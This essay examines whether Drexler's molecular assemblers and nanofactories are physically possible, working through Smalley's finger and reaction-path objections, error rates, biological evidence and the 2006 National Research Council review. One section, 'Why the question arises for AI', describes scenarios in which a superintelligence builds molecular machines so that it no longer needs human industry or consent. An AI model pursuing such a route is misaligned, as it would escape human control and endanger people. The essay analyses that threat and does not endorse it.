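# Physical Limits and Engineering Difficulties in Objections to Molecular Nanotechnology

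## What a molecular assembler is supposed to do

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that would build structures by holding reactive molecules in chosen positions, so that they bond where its designer intends. Nobody has built one. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s and called it "nanotechnology", a word most scientists now use for other work on very small things. He has since preferred "molecular manufacturing" and "atomically precise manufacturing". His best-known critic, the Nobel prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, thought such machines were physically impossible.

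### From random collisions to placed molecules

In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet by chance rather than being put in place one by one. A chemist dissolves the ingredients, and the molecules tumble through the liquid, hitting the solvent and each other at every angle, until some of them meet in a way that lets them react. The chemist chooses the ingredients, temperature and catalyst, and much of the skill lies in making the wanted reaction happen faster than the others.

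Drexler (2023), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the electronic edition of his 1986 book, gives an example of a change that this kind of control can seldom make: replacing one particular hydrogen atom on a lumpy molecule without touching the other ninety-nine on its surface. A reagent stirred into the flask will usually attack several of them. Chemists do build long molecules in an exact order, but mostly as chains. A DNA synthesizer anchors one end of a strand to a solid surface, then repeatedly adds a unit and washes away the surplus, which works because the strand has only one place to grow.

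Mechanosynthesis means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. A machine would carry one molecule to a chosen spot on another and hold it there until the bond forms, rather than rely on chance collisions. *What is a Nanofactory?*, from the Nanofactory Collaboration, an informal research network that began in 2000, describes the cycle. A tool approaches the workpiece's surface and adds or removes one or more atoms, then withdraws, reloads and returns to the next site. The process would probably run in a very high vacuum so that stray molecules can't react there first.

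Drexler sketched one such step for an exchange of letters with Smalley, which Baum presented in *Nanotechnology* (Chemical & Engineering News, 2003). The tool carries a reactive carbon group, attached by a double bond. It moves the group up to a strained double bond on the workpiece, and the group inserts into that bond. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one half of its own double bond to the group, and pulls to break the other half, leaving the carbon on the workpiece.

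Drexler claims this has two advantages over mixing chemicals in a flask. Molecules that never come near each other cannot react by mistake, so most side reactions should disappear. A machine can also press two molecules together at the best angle while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second. Even if each step lasts a millionth of a second, that allows about a million well-aimed attempts.

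Living cells already do something similar. An enzyme holds small molecules together until they bond. The ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, joins amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Drexler's 1986 case relied heavily on these examples, which show that a machine made of molecules can follow a program. They are weaker evidence about building with diamond or metal, because the ribosome makes one kind of bond, in water, at the end of a chain, whereas an assembler would have to make many kinds at any point on a solid object.

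### Feynman, Drexler and the claims of "Nanosystems"

Most histories begin with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society in December 1959. The published text, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), proposed using machines to build successively smaller machines. An operator would control a set of mechanical hands at one-quarter size. Those hands would build tools and another set of hands one-quarter their own size, and so on, with ten copies at each stage. Feynman calculated that a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would use less than 2 percent of the material in one full-sized lathe. He expected that each generation of tools would need its accuracy restored before it could build the next, and that tiny parts would cling together, so that a loosened nut would not drop off its bolt.

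At the end of the talk, Feynman asked whether people might one day arrange atoms one by one, and he saw nothing in the principles of physics against it. He added that the arrangement has to be chemically stable, a condition that popular accounts often omit. He also joked that by the time physicists could make any molecule, chemists would have learned to do it their own way, and the physicists' machines would be useless.

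Drexler proposed building up from molecules. His first paper on the subject, *Molecular Engineering* (1981), argued that once people could design proteins, they could use them to build molecular machinery that could position reactive groups with atomic precision. Freitas and Merkle, two advocates of the idea, quote the reasoning behind this claim in their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004): heat makes a typical structure vibrate by only a modest fraction of the distance between neighbouring atoms, so a tool can still reach the right atom.

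"Engines of Creation" brought this idea to a general audience in 1986. It proposed that protein machines would build a second generation of machines, called assemblers, from tougher material. Assemblers would work in acid or vacuum, use almost any reactive molecule that chemists use, and add a few atoms at a time to a workpiece. Drexler expected the results to spread across the world within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest.

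Drexler made the technical argument in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Before presenting any design for a factory, *Nanosystems* covers how far heat and quantum effects blur a part's position, how often a step goes wrong, and how much energy turns to waste heat. One of its designs is a robot arm 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) long and 30 across. The arm has about four million atoms in 49 parts, and Drexler calculated that it might misplace a molecule only once in 10<sup>15</sup> operations.

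GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a short review that the charity evaluator published in 2015, lists the performance Drexler claimed in the book. It includes:

- positioning of reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres
- more than a million operations per second for each device
- assembly of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours
- production systems that can double themselves in the same time

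These figures are calculated, and no one has measured any of them on a working machine, but they are consistent with one another. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms. A single device placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 trillion years to place them all, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> devices. Freitas and Merkle put the volume of Drexler's arm, with its supports, at about 140,000 cubic nanometres, so that many arms would fit into less than one cubic centimetre, though the conveyors, power supply and cooling would need a good deal more room. It is hard to see how anyone could obtain so many arms without machines that make machines, which is why discussions of assemblers keep returning to them.

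### Universal assemblers, nanofactories and replicators

People who argue about assemblers are often arguing about different machines.

Drexler says he never meant "universal assembler" in the strong sense found in popular accounts, where it can make anything at all. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), notes taken by a grant-making organisation, he points out that he used the phrase in a section heading of "Engines of Creation" (1986). Freitas and Merkle confirm that it appears only in that heading and nowhere in "Nanosystems". They also quote Drexler's statement in "Engines of Creation" that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". But readers had some reason to come away with the stronger idea, because under the same heading Drexler wrote that assemblers would build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow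 to exist".

Since 1992 he has defended the nanofactory, an enclosed system of many molecular machines that makes large products from simple chemicals and might sit on a desk. The Nanofactory Collaboration would supply it with natural gas, propane or acetylene, along with electric power and cooling. Computers would control the work and conveyors would carry the parts. The smallest devices would bond molecules into small blocks, and successively larger devices would join the blocks until the product was finished. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares the paths of the parts to a tree, with the smallest pieces entering along the twigs and the product leaving by the trunk. A nanofactory could hold many specialised machines and so make a wide range of goods, but only those its machines and programming language allow.

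A molecular assembler would mainly make diamondoid, which in this field means any stiff, densely bonded solid, such as diamond, carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide or sapphire. Chemists usually use the word for a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons. Designers want diamondoid materials because a stiff part stays where the machine puts it. Proteins are floppy, and they stop working when dried, frozen or cooked.

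A free-living replicator, by contrast, would copy itself in the open, finding its own materials and energy as a bacterium does. The best-known scenario is "grey goo", in which such machines multiply until they have consumed much of the living world. GiveWell reports Drexler's view that grey goo is possible in principle but could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design it on purpose.

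Replicators and nanofactories would both be able to make copies, since Drexler expects one nanofactory to build the parts of another, but they differ in what they need from outside. A nanofactory gets purified ingredients, a power supply and a sealed interior. A replicator has to cope with air, water and dirt, and carry its whole manufacturing system with it. An objection based on contamination might therefore rule out many replicators without ruling out nanofactories. Drexler complains that critics have often argued against one machine and claimed to have refuted another. He has a point, though his own first book contributed a lot to the confusion.

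### The scales involved

Four quantities come up in nearly every argument about whether these machines could work.

| Quantity | Usual unit | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an atom | nanometre (nm) | about 0.25 nm across in an ordinary metal; neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nm apart |
| Bond energy: the energy needed to break a bond | electronvolt (eV) | about 3.6 eV for a single carbon-carbon bond; about 0.2 eV for the weak bond between two water molecules |
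| Thermal energy, kT: Boltzmann's constant times temperature, the scale of random molecular motion | electronvolt (eV) | about 0.026 eV at room temperature; about 0.0004 eV at the temperature of liquid helium |
| Stiffness: the force needed to displace a part by a given distance | newton per metre (N/m) | about 450 N/m to stretch a carbon-carbon bond; a few tens to bend it sideways |

Breaking a carbon-carbon bond takes about 140 times the thermal energy at room temperature, so diamond stays intact. Breaking the bond between two water molecules takes only about eight times the thermal energy, so these bonds constantly break and re-form, which lets water flow.

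Pushing a spring of stiffness *k* through a distance *x* takes ½*kx*² of energy. Moving a part held with a stiffness of 10 N/m by 0.1 nm takes about 0.3 eV, or twelve times the thermal energy kT, so heat will seldom move it that far. If the part's mounting has a stiffness of only 1 N/m, the same movement takes little more than kT, and heat will cause it constantly. Since 0.1 nm is less than the width of an atom, a soft machine may deliver its molecule to the wrong neighbouring atom.

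The scanning probe microscope is the nearest thing in today's laboratories to an assembler's arm. It images single atoms with a very sharp tip held close to a surface, rather than with light, and can also use the tip to move them. In one common type, the scanning tunnelling microscope, the tip hovers less than a nanometre above the surface and a small electric current leaks across the gap. The current falls roughly tenfold for every 0.1 nm that the gap widens, so the instrument can sweep the tip across the surface, raise and lower it to keep the current steady, and record the heights as a map in which single atoms appear as bumps. Another type, the atomic force microscope, measures the force between the tip and the surface.

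The operator can drag an atom, pick it up or break a bond by bringing the tip closer or applying a pulse of voltage. Researchers at IBM used such a microscope to spell their company's name in single atoms. But the microscope is large enough to see and handle, and it usually performs one operation at a time. Drexler proposed shrinking the arm to a hundred nanometres and running vast numbers of these arms at once.

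### Why the question arises for AI

Assemblers have been discussed alongside artificial intelligence from the beginning. "Engines of Creation" warns, in a passage Baum quotes, that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines pose basic threats" to people and to life on Earth. Some more recent scenarios of AI catastrophe combine the two threats. In these, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at every kind of intellectual work, designs molecular machines, gets them built, and no longer needs human industry or consent. How seriously to take that step depends on what prevents such machines from being built. A law of nature that forbids them would constrain a superintelligence too, but if human chemists have merely lacked the time, money or right design, a much better designer might soon succeed.

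## How to tell an impossible machine from a difficult one

A machine is impossible if no design for it would ever work, including designs nobody has thought of yet. Proving this takes a law of nature that rules out every design at once, because even a long list of failed designs leaves open the possibility that another would work. Showing that a machine is possible takes much less, since one workable design proves it.

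Refuting one design for a molecular assembler does not show that assemblers are impossible. A design that breaks no known physical law may still not work. Both points are easy to overlook because nobody can yet settle the matter by building an assembler.

### Four classes of objection

Objections to assemblers fall into four classes, which differ in what a critic has to show and in how easily a better designer could overcome them.

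| Class | What the critic has to show | What a much better designer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | A bound follows from natural law and holds for every possible design | Only build something that stays within the bound |
| Design-specific failure | One design, material or operating condition does not work | Try another |
| Engineering difficulty | The obstacle is cost, tools, time, knowledge or labour, and no natural law makes it permanent | Perhaps overcome it, given enough resources |
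| Unsettled question | Present theory and experiment can neither uphold nor dismiss the objection | Find out, though the answer may be that the machine fails |

A physical limit rules out perpetual motion. For centuries inventors proposed wheels with weights on hinged arms, arranged so that the weights on one side always hang farther out and seem to keep the wheel turning. An engineer can find the fault in such a wheel: the other side always has more weights, closer in, so the turning effects cancel. But if the next inventor adds a magnet or a water tank, the engineer has to start again. Conservation of energy rules out all these machines at once. After a full cycle, every part is back where it started with the same energy as before, so the energy for any work the machine has done must have come from outside. This reasoning doesn't depend on the machine's parts, so it also applies to designs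 that nobody has proposed yet.

Powered flight before 1903 was a different case. Inventors had built many aircraft that did not fly, but each failed because of its particular design. Birds had already proved that something heavier than air could fly. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, notes that the failures showed only that good designs were hard to find.

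Shortly before the Wright brothers flew, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb used a rule of geometry to argue against flying machines. Doubling every dimension of a machine gives its wings four times the area but makes it eight times as heavy, so a machine big enough to carry a person seemed too heavy to fly. The rule is true and still applies to airliners, but Newcomb's conclusion also assumed that the larger machine would fly no faster than the small one. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can support its weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast. The Wrights still faced the engineering difficulties of getting a light enough engine and finding a way to steer. An objection that cites a physical law against assemblers is worth checking for a similar extra assumption about the design.

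A demand for zero errors is harder to classify because it combines two objections. The first is that errors can't be ruled out. This is a physical limit, because heat gives any assembler above absolute zero some small probability of putting an atom in the wrong place. But an assembler may not have to be free of errors. The objection that matters is the second, that errors would be too frequent for the product to work.

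Whether assembly errors rule out a machine depends on the error rate and the number of steps. According to the US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the chance of an error somewhere in a product is roughly the sum of the chances at each step, so complicated products are the most likely to contain errors. If a machine placed the four million atoms of Drexler's robot arm one by one and got one in a million wrong, the average arm would contain four errors, and fewer than two arms in a hundred would be perfect. At one error in a billion, more than 99 in a hundred would be perfect. Even at Drexler's rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup>, a kilogram of carbon placed atom by atom would contain about 50 billion misplaced atoms.

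A factory can tolerate such errors if its products still work with a few faults or if it catches the faults in time. The National Research Council committee describes how real manufacturing systems restrict how parts can meet and remove bad components before the next stage. Cells survive with much worse accuracy than Drexler's. A ribosome typically inserts one wrong amino acid in every few thousand.

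### Designing machines that nobody can build

Drexler's case that assemblers are possible uses what he calls exploratory engineering, which applies well-established physics to machines that nobody can yet build. The early steps resemble ordinary design work, but, as LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* explains, an ordinary engineer designs a product in order to make it, while an exploratory engineer designs one to learn what a future factory could make.

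His standard example is the rocket. In the early twentieth century, as he writes in a passage reproduced in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), people understood the physics of rocket propulsion well but lacked the expertise and metalworking to build large aerospace vehicles. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the essential formula in 1903. The speed a rocket gains, ignoring gravity and air, is

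speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass when full ÷ mass when empty)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Getting into orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, with an allowance for gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4. The rocket therefore has to weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty, which is demanding but not absurd for a metal tank, and dropping empty stages on the way up makes it easier. Someone could work this out decades before anyone could build the tank.

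Exploratory engineering aims for a lower bound, a level of performance that future technology could at least reach. An exploratory engineer therefore chooses parts that are easy to analyse over parts that might work better, assumes unfavourable values where the true ones are uncertain, and leaves a wide margin. For example, *Nanosystems* includes a computer made of sliding rods, which, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronics on that scale. Drexler did not expect rods to be the best way to compute.

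Robert Freitas applied the same approach to blood in 1998. He designed an artificial red cell, a hollow sphere of diamond or sapphire a thousandth of a millimetre across, to carry compressed oxygen. He calculated that the shell could withstand 100,000 atmospheres but set the pressure at only 1,000, so the shell would hold even if he had overestimated its strength tenfold. At that pressure, the cell would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a natural red cell.

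Such a margin protects against errors in the quantities a designer included, but not against a missing part. Anything put into the bloodstream has to avoid provoking the body, and Freitas dealt with this by giving the cell a diamond surface, reasoning that diamond is inert. The design's hundredfold margin for pressure would not help if blood reacted badly to trillions of tiny diamond spheres. If Anyone Builds It, which admires the design, accepts that it might well not work as drawn.

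The same difficulty affects *Nanosystems*, because much of it leaves out atomic detail. An appendix on method has a section called "Confidence despite reduced detail", and Drexler's design for the arm treats its parts as blocks of solid material with a known stiffness, without specifying where each atom goes. This is a reasonable way to estimate how far an arm will bend, but it cannot be used to tell whether a particular gear has a stable arrangement of atoms, or whether any sequence of reactions would produce it.

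The physicist Richard Jones is one of the few critics to have read Drexler's *Nanosystems* closely, and his assessment in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* is fair. He finds no obvious errors in the book and no obvious breach of physical law. But many of its vital components remain "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out design, and he expects the whole scheme to be far harder than its supporters think. The lack of a refutation is weak evidence that the scheme would work, because a chemist gains little by publishing a proof that somebody else's hypothetical machine would fail.

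How much the black boxes matter depends on whether there are substitutes for them. Suppose, for illustration, that a nanofactory needs ten uncertain components and each has a 90 percent chance of working. The chance that all ten work is only about 35 percent. If each component has a second, unrelated option that also has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance of having all ten rises to about 90 percent. This is why advocates don't worry much when individual proposals fail. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024), Jacob Rintamaki, a supporter who is trying to repeat some of the key experiments, summarises Drexler as saying in his preface that critics should not use bad designs to discredit the entire field.

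But the calculation works only if the options fail for different reasons. In comments on Jones's page, Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works on moving atoms with microscopes, suggests that they may not. He had found that the basic physics of surfaces caused problems for one scheme for building diamond, and he expected similar problems in every system proposed for mechanosynthesis. If he is right, twenty alternatives may be little better than one. His point does not prove that assemblers are impossible, since he has not derived it from a law that covers all surfaces, but it does mean that someone who claims to have many alternatives should show that they don't all share the same problems.

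Freitas and Merkle defend the method on practical grounds, arguing that researchers who refuse to analyse anything they cannot build will take longer to learn how to build it. That is a good reason to make sketches, but it doesn't establish how much confidence they deserve. Rintamaki writes that the mathematics of *Nanosystems* "seems to work enough to be interesting", even if the real machines would turn out slower or weaker, and he counts only a handful of relevant experiments.

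Exploratory engineering also provides very little evidence about when a machine will be built. The economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), but points out that the same conclusions would fit several more centuries of steady progress. In a talk described in the Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* (2014), Drexler himself warned policymakers not to rely on the technology because no one knows how long it would take to develop.

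### What living cells prove

Living things offer a different kind of evidence, because their molecular machines already work. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the fullest recent version of this argument, though some of its steps are stronger than others. It argues that much better molecular machines must be possible because ribosomes and algae exist, evolution is a poor designer, and protein is a poor material.

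Living cells contain molecular machines. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, walks along a fibre at up to 200 steps a second. ATP synthase, which makes the cell's main energy-carrying molecule, has a rotor driven by a flow of protons. Some algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre across, run on sunlight and double their numbers in less than a day. Any objection that would also rule out these algae is wrong. These examples refute the claims that heat must stop every molecular machine from working and that nothing so small could copy itself.

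Cells also make materials other than protein. Ribosomes make enzymes, some of which build lignin, the tough, heavily bonded polymer in wood. Other proteins help lay down the mineral in bone. *If Anyone Builds It* infers, as Drexler did in the 1980s, that engineers could use proteins to make the first tools for building machinery made of harder materials. That is plausible, but a working diamond machine is very different from wood or bone.

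Natural selection mostly produces designs that can be reached through small steps, each useful in itself. Even a mutation that raises its carriers' reproduction by 3 percent, which is a large advantage, has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population. In a population of 100,000, the spread takes 768 generations on average. Changes that help only in combination are even less likely to spread. If five gene variants are each present in a tenth of a population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, and its offspring will usually lose the combination. Natural selection has produced a freely rotating wheel only three times, always as a molecular machine, and it gave the giraffe a nerve about 15 feet long that runs down the neck and back up to the throat.

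This explains well enough why nature contains no diamond robot arms even if such arms would work, since an arm is no use to a bacterium until it is finished. But most of the comical examples are of anatomy, and molecules have undergone far more evolution. If Anyone Builds It itself describes the rotary machines in cells as extremely efficient. Also, showing that evolution would have missed a better machine does not show that a better machine is possible.

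If Anyone Builds It compares the forces that fold a protein to static cling, and describes them as tens or hundreds of times weaker than the bonds in diamond. This is misleading as a description of protein, because a protein's backbone is a chain of strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, as the website acknowledges in a footnote. Some proteins also have strong cross-links, which help make fingernails hard. The weak forces hold the chain in its folded shape, so heat can unfold a protein without breaking the chain. Many small proteins fold up again when they cool.

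The comparison still has some merit. Diamond has strong bonds in every direction, which give it the stiffness that an assembler's arm needs, but it is also brittle and doesn't flex. Many enzymes change shape as they grip a molecule and couldn't work if they were rigid, so the same stiffness may make diamond a worse material for a catalyst.

Engineers could very likely make molecular machines that are stronger than biological ones or survive more extreme temperatures, since people have already outdone living things in many other ways. But it does not follow that they could make the particular machines described in *Nanosystems*. Jones accepts that cells prove some radical nanotechnology is possible, but says that they work on quite different principles from scaled-down mechanical engineering. Similarly, birds showed before 1903 that flight was possible, but not that a machine with fixed wings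 and a petrol engine could fly.

Ben Snodin, who studied the future of nanotechnology as a researcher at Rethink Priorities, has a useful way of marking where the proof from biology runs out. He separates atomically precise manufacturing into three levels:

- Core: nanoscale machines with an exact atomic structure mechanically assemble small molecules into useful products that are just as exact.
- Complex: an intricate system of very stiff machines does this in a vacuum, at many operations a second, and passes the results to larger and larger assembly machines.
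- Consequential: a complex system makes a wide range of high-performance products for no more than $1,000 a kilogram, and each kilogram of machinery turns out a kilogram of product in three days or less.

Ribosomes prove that the core version is possible. Nature has no example of the complex version, or therefore of the consequential version, which has to meet all the same requirements and more. Some algae double in less than a day, which already beats the three-day target, though that target is about 26 times slower than the rate Drexler claimed in 1992. But algae have no stiff machinery working in a vacuum and can't make an engine or a computer on request, so objections to those features have to be judged without evidence from biology.

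### The verdict that a national review declined to give

In 2006 the US National Research Council published *A Matter of Size*, a review of the government's nanotechnology programme. The committee had to judge whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure as they jostle together, was a technically feasible way to make things. After holding a workshop of experts in February 2005, it found much of the question easy to answer. Industry already used self-assembly to make materials such as semi-permeable membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors. For very complicated products, self-assembly alone would fail because it cannot correct errors.

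The committee then asked more broadly whether a manufacturing system could build complex objects from many components with molecular precision, a question that covered Drexler's proposals. *Molecular Self-Assembly*, the chapter that gives its answer, partly supports both sides. Experiments that removed single hydrogen atoms from silicon suggested to the members that no fundamental physical barrier prevents patterning a surface atom by atom. They also noted that many scientists expect chemists will eventually be able to build nearly any stable structure from the bottom up. But they saw a "gulf" between that prospect and the cheap manufacture of computers or buildings. To make large objects, the machines would have to work very fast, with very few errors and almost perfect energy efficiency. Drexler and others had offered technical arguments that this was attainable, which the committee neither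 endorsed nor rejected.

The reason, according to the review's closing paragraph, is that people could calculate the performance of such systems in theory but could not reliably predict their eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency. Nor could they reliably predict the quality of the products or the best route for research.

This means that how well a nanofactory could perform was still unsettled in 2006. The committee identified no physical law that rules out the machines, but that does not show they would work. A later review by Open Philanthropy also found little consensus about whether they were feasible. People on either side can quote the 2006 document selectively, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, chose the encouraging part for its headline, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.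 The headline was accurate, since the committee wanted funding to go to researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theoretical models. More calculation alone was unlikely to settle the question.

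## Whether molecules can be steered into the right reaction

A machine could put two molecules exactly where its designer wanted them and still make the wrong product, because molecules that meet can often react in more than one way. Chemists had this doubt about assemblers early on, and Richard Smalley made it famous. People often treat his two arguments as one. The first is that controlling a reaction would take more mechanical fingers than could fit around it. The second is that pushing molecules together seldom produces the intended reaction, so a machine that works by pushing could make very little.

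### What chemists told a journalist in 1990

The science journalist Simson Garfinkel showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists he respected, and many of them laughed. In *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990), a four-part debate with Drexler in the Whole Earth Review, Garfinkel complained that Drexler treated atoms like a model-maker's wooden sticks and styrofoam balls. In a real reaction, the electrons move and the atoms rearrange in response.

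Garfinkel also described the problem Smalley would later call "sticky fingers." A robot arm could easily pick up a single atom, since lone atoms stick to almost anything they touch, but releasing it might take more energy than the machine had. Larger fragments are easier to handle, and proteins do so routinely. But Garfinkel wrote that nearly every fragment needs its own protein, because other proteins can't hold it or can't release it.

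Drexler conceded that his language had sometimes suggested building atom by atom, when he meant positioning reactive groups. He argued that an assembler's arm would pick up specialised tools with a standard handle, so it would not have to grip every kind of molecule, and that a limited range of tools could make a wide variety of products. Garfinkel replied that this only restated the question of how so few tools could make so much. Drexler answered that organic chemists, living things and home workshops all make many products with few tools, but his answer was too brief to settle the question.

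Drexler and Garfinkel also argued about a square ring of carbon atoms in one of Drexler's designs for a mechanical computer. The ring resembled cyclobutadiene, a substance that starts to react with itself at only 25 degrees above absolute zero, and Garfinkel concluded that the computer would disintegrate. But at that temperature the rings join in pairs rather than fall apart. They can do this only if they meet at the right angle, and the structure of the machine would keep them from meeting. Chemists already keep such rings intact at room temperature by surrounding them with bulky side chains. Drexler was right about this, and he reported that Rick Danheiser, a chemist whom Garfinkel had quoted against him, agreed. Holding molecules in position works well to stop them from reacting with each other, but it helps much less against a molecule that rearranges on its own. Drexler accepted that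 this kind of instability could count against a design.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley outlined his finger argument in a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He developed it in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001), where he wrote that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive.

Smalley's article (quoted in Finney 2001, a mailing list post) starts from the fact that the electrons bonding atoms respond to the position of every atom nearby, so moving one atom disturbs the others. In the interview he put the number of atoms that matter at 10 or 20. Each can move in three directions, so a reaction may involve 60 movements, and he thought a machine would have to control all of them, which would take a manipulator for every atom. But the reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across, and manipulators, which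 are also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because a manipulator's atoms would bond to the atom it carried and often fail to release it in the right spot.

Smalley was right that neighbouring atoms matter, but wrong to suppose that a machine has to hold each one. In the 2003 exchange that Baum introduced, Drexler replied that the atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours and so don't each need a finger to hold them. A tool that carries a methyl group, which is one carbon atom with three hydrogens, has to hold only the carbon because the hydrogens move with it. Reactions in a flask need no fingers either; a chemist making aspirin does not individually control any of the 60 movements involved.

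Smalley's own account of how atoms move helps to explain why this works. He wrote that they move so as to minimise the free energy of their surroundings, which roughly means that they move towards lower energy until they reach a stable arrangement. If so, nobody has to push each atom into place. The designer still has to make sure that the atoms settle into the right arrangement, but there are ways to do that without extra fingers.

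Not every reaction needs many tools. Freitas and Merkle point out that many involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope.

Crowding does matter in some cases. Merkle has discussed reactions that use two, three or four tools at once. In the comments on *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, a post on Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, Philip Moriarty warned that the tools or their mounts might get in each other's way in one of the reactions in "Nanosystems". Another commenter, Ian Ollmann, noted that a tool can't reach some places, such as the inside of a closed carbon cage. A builder would have to put an atom there before closing the cage. Thick tools therefore limit which reactions a machine can use, and in what order, but they do not make the machine impossible.

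Stickiness is also a real difficulty, because a tool must hold its load firmly while carrying it and then release it. In the ribosome, each amino acid arrives bonded to a carrier molecule, and the reaction that links it to the next amino acid also breaks its bond to the carrier. Drexler's proposed tool for placing carbon would twist and pull itself free. Neither method works for every load, but one success is enough to refute the claim that sticky tools are a fundamental barrier.

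Drexler and seven colleagues answered the article in 2001, and in April 2003 Drexler sent Smalley an open letter accusing him of attacking a straw man. Drexler's 1981 paper supports the charge, since it describes manipulators that use tools to position "molecular objects", as Freitas and Merkle record. Drexler's popular writing had invited the misreading, but Smalley was still wrong about the proposal. His argument rules out only a machine with a separate finger for every atom, which nobody had suggested building.

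In his reply, Smalley tried to extend the argument to whole molecules, claiming that a larger building block has more atoms and so needs even more fingers. This repeats the original mistake, because bonds hold the atoms of a larger block together just as they do in a smaller one.

### Paths, barriers and unwanted reactions

In his closing letter of 2003, Smalley relied less on his objection about manipulator fingers. He compared chemistry to love, which you can't bring about by pushing a boy and a girl together. A robot arm moves a molecule in a few directions, but the reaction has to follow a particular path, called a reaction coordinate, through a space with many dimensions.

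A hydrogen atom moving from one neighbour to another shows what he meant. Suppose a machine lowers a tool towards a hydrogen atom on a silicon surface, and the tool's tip has a carbon atom with a free bond. Two distances describe most of what happens next: hydrogen to silicon and hydrogen to carbon. These distances can be the two axes of a map on which height represents the energy of the atoms. The hydrogen starts in a valley, bonded to the silicon. The valley where it is bonded to the carbon is about 2 eV deeper, according to *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), a paper from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies.

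A ridge usually separates two such valleys. The reaction coordinate is the easiest route between them, over the lowest pass, and the energy barrier is the height of that pass above the starting valley. The machine controls only the gap between the tool and the surface. As the gap narrows, the pass gets lower, until the hydrogen crosses on its own. A few reactions have no barrier. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes calculations by Merkle and a colleague in which a tool brings a carbon atom up to a diamond surface and the bond forms without one.

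The map for 20 atoms has 60 directions, so nobody can draw it, but it still has valleys and passes. A competing reaction is another pass out of the same starting valley. For instance, the designer may want the carbon to bond to a bare silicon atom, but the carbon takes a hydrogen from a neighbouring silicon atom instead. CBN's researchers report this unwanted reaction in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). They suggest that the tool may have flexed sideways, that the aim may have been slightly off, or that the hydrogen may have tunnelled, passing through the energy barrier instead of over it.

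If heat carries the atoms over the passes, and they try both equally often, the balance between two reactions depends on the difference between their barriers, Δ*E*:

wanted reactions ÷ unwanted reactions = *e*<sup>Δ*E*/*kT*</sup>

At room temperature, where *kT* is 0.026 eV, a difference of 0.1 eV between the reaction barriers gives about 47 wanted reactions for each unwanted one. That ratio would be excellent in a flask but far too low for a factory that places millions of atoms. An error rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup>, which Drexler calculated for misplaced molecules, would require the unwanted reaction's barrier to be about 0.9 eV higher than the wanted reaction's.

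Positioning can supply much of that difference if the unwanted reaction happens at a different site. A tool held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre needs about 0.9 eV to bend sideways by 0.17 nanometres, less than the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. But positioning alone helps much less when both reactions start from the same atoms in the same place. The outcome then depends mainly on the chemistry of the tool and the surface, and on how the tool moves.

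Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, give a clear example. The team, which works at CBN and includes both Freitas and Merkle, wanted to leave a pair of carbon atoms on bare silicon. A germanium atom in the tool held the pair. When the researchers pushed the tool and the surface together, the free end of the pair bonded to a silicon atom, so that pulling them apart strained a short chain of bonds. Three things could then happen:

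- The germanium-carbon bond, with an energy of 5.21 eV, breaks and the carbon stays on the surface.
- The new silicon-carbon bond, at 5.18 eV, breaks and everything returns to its starting position.
- The silicon atom comes away with the tool. Three bonds hold it to the surface, each of about 2.2 to 2.6 eV.

Breaking all three silicon bonds at once would take more energy than breaking either of the other bonds, but they can break one after another. A straight push and pull left the carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Much as Smalley had predicted, the push produced a reaction, but often not the one the team wanted.

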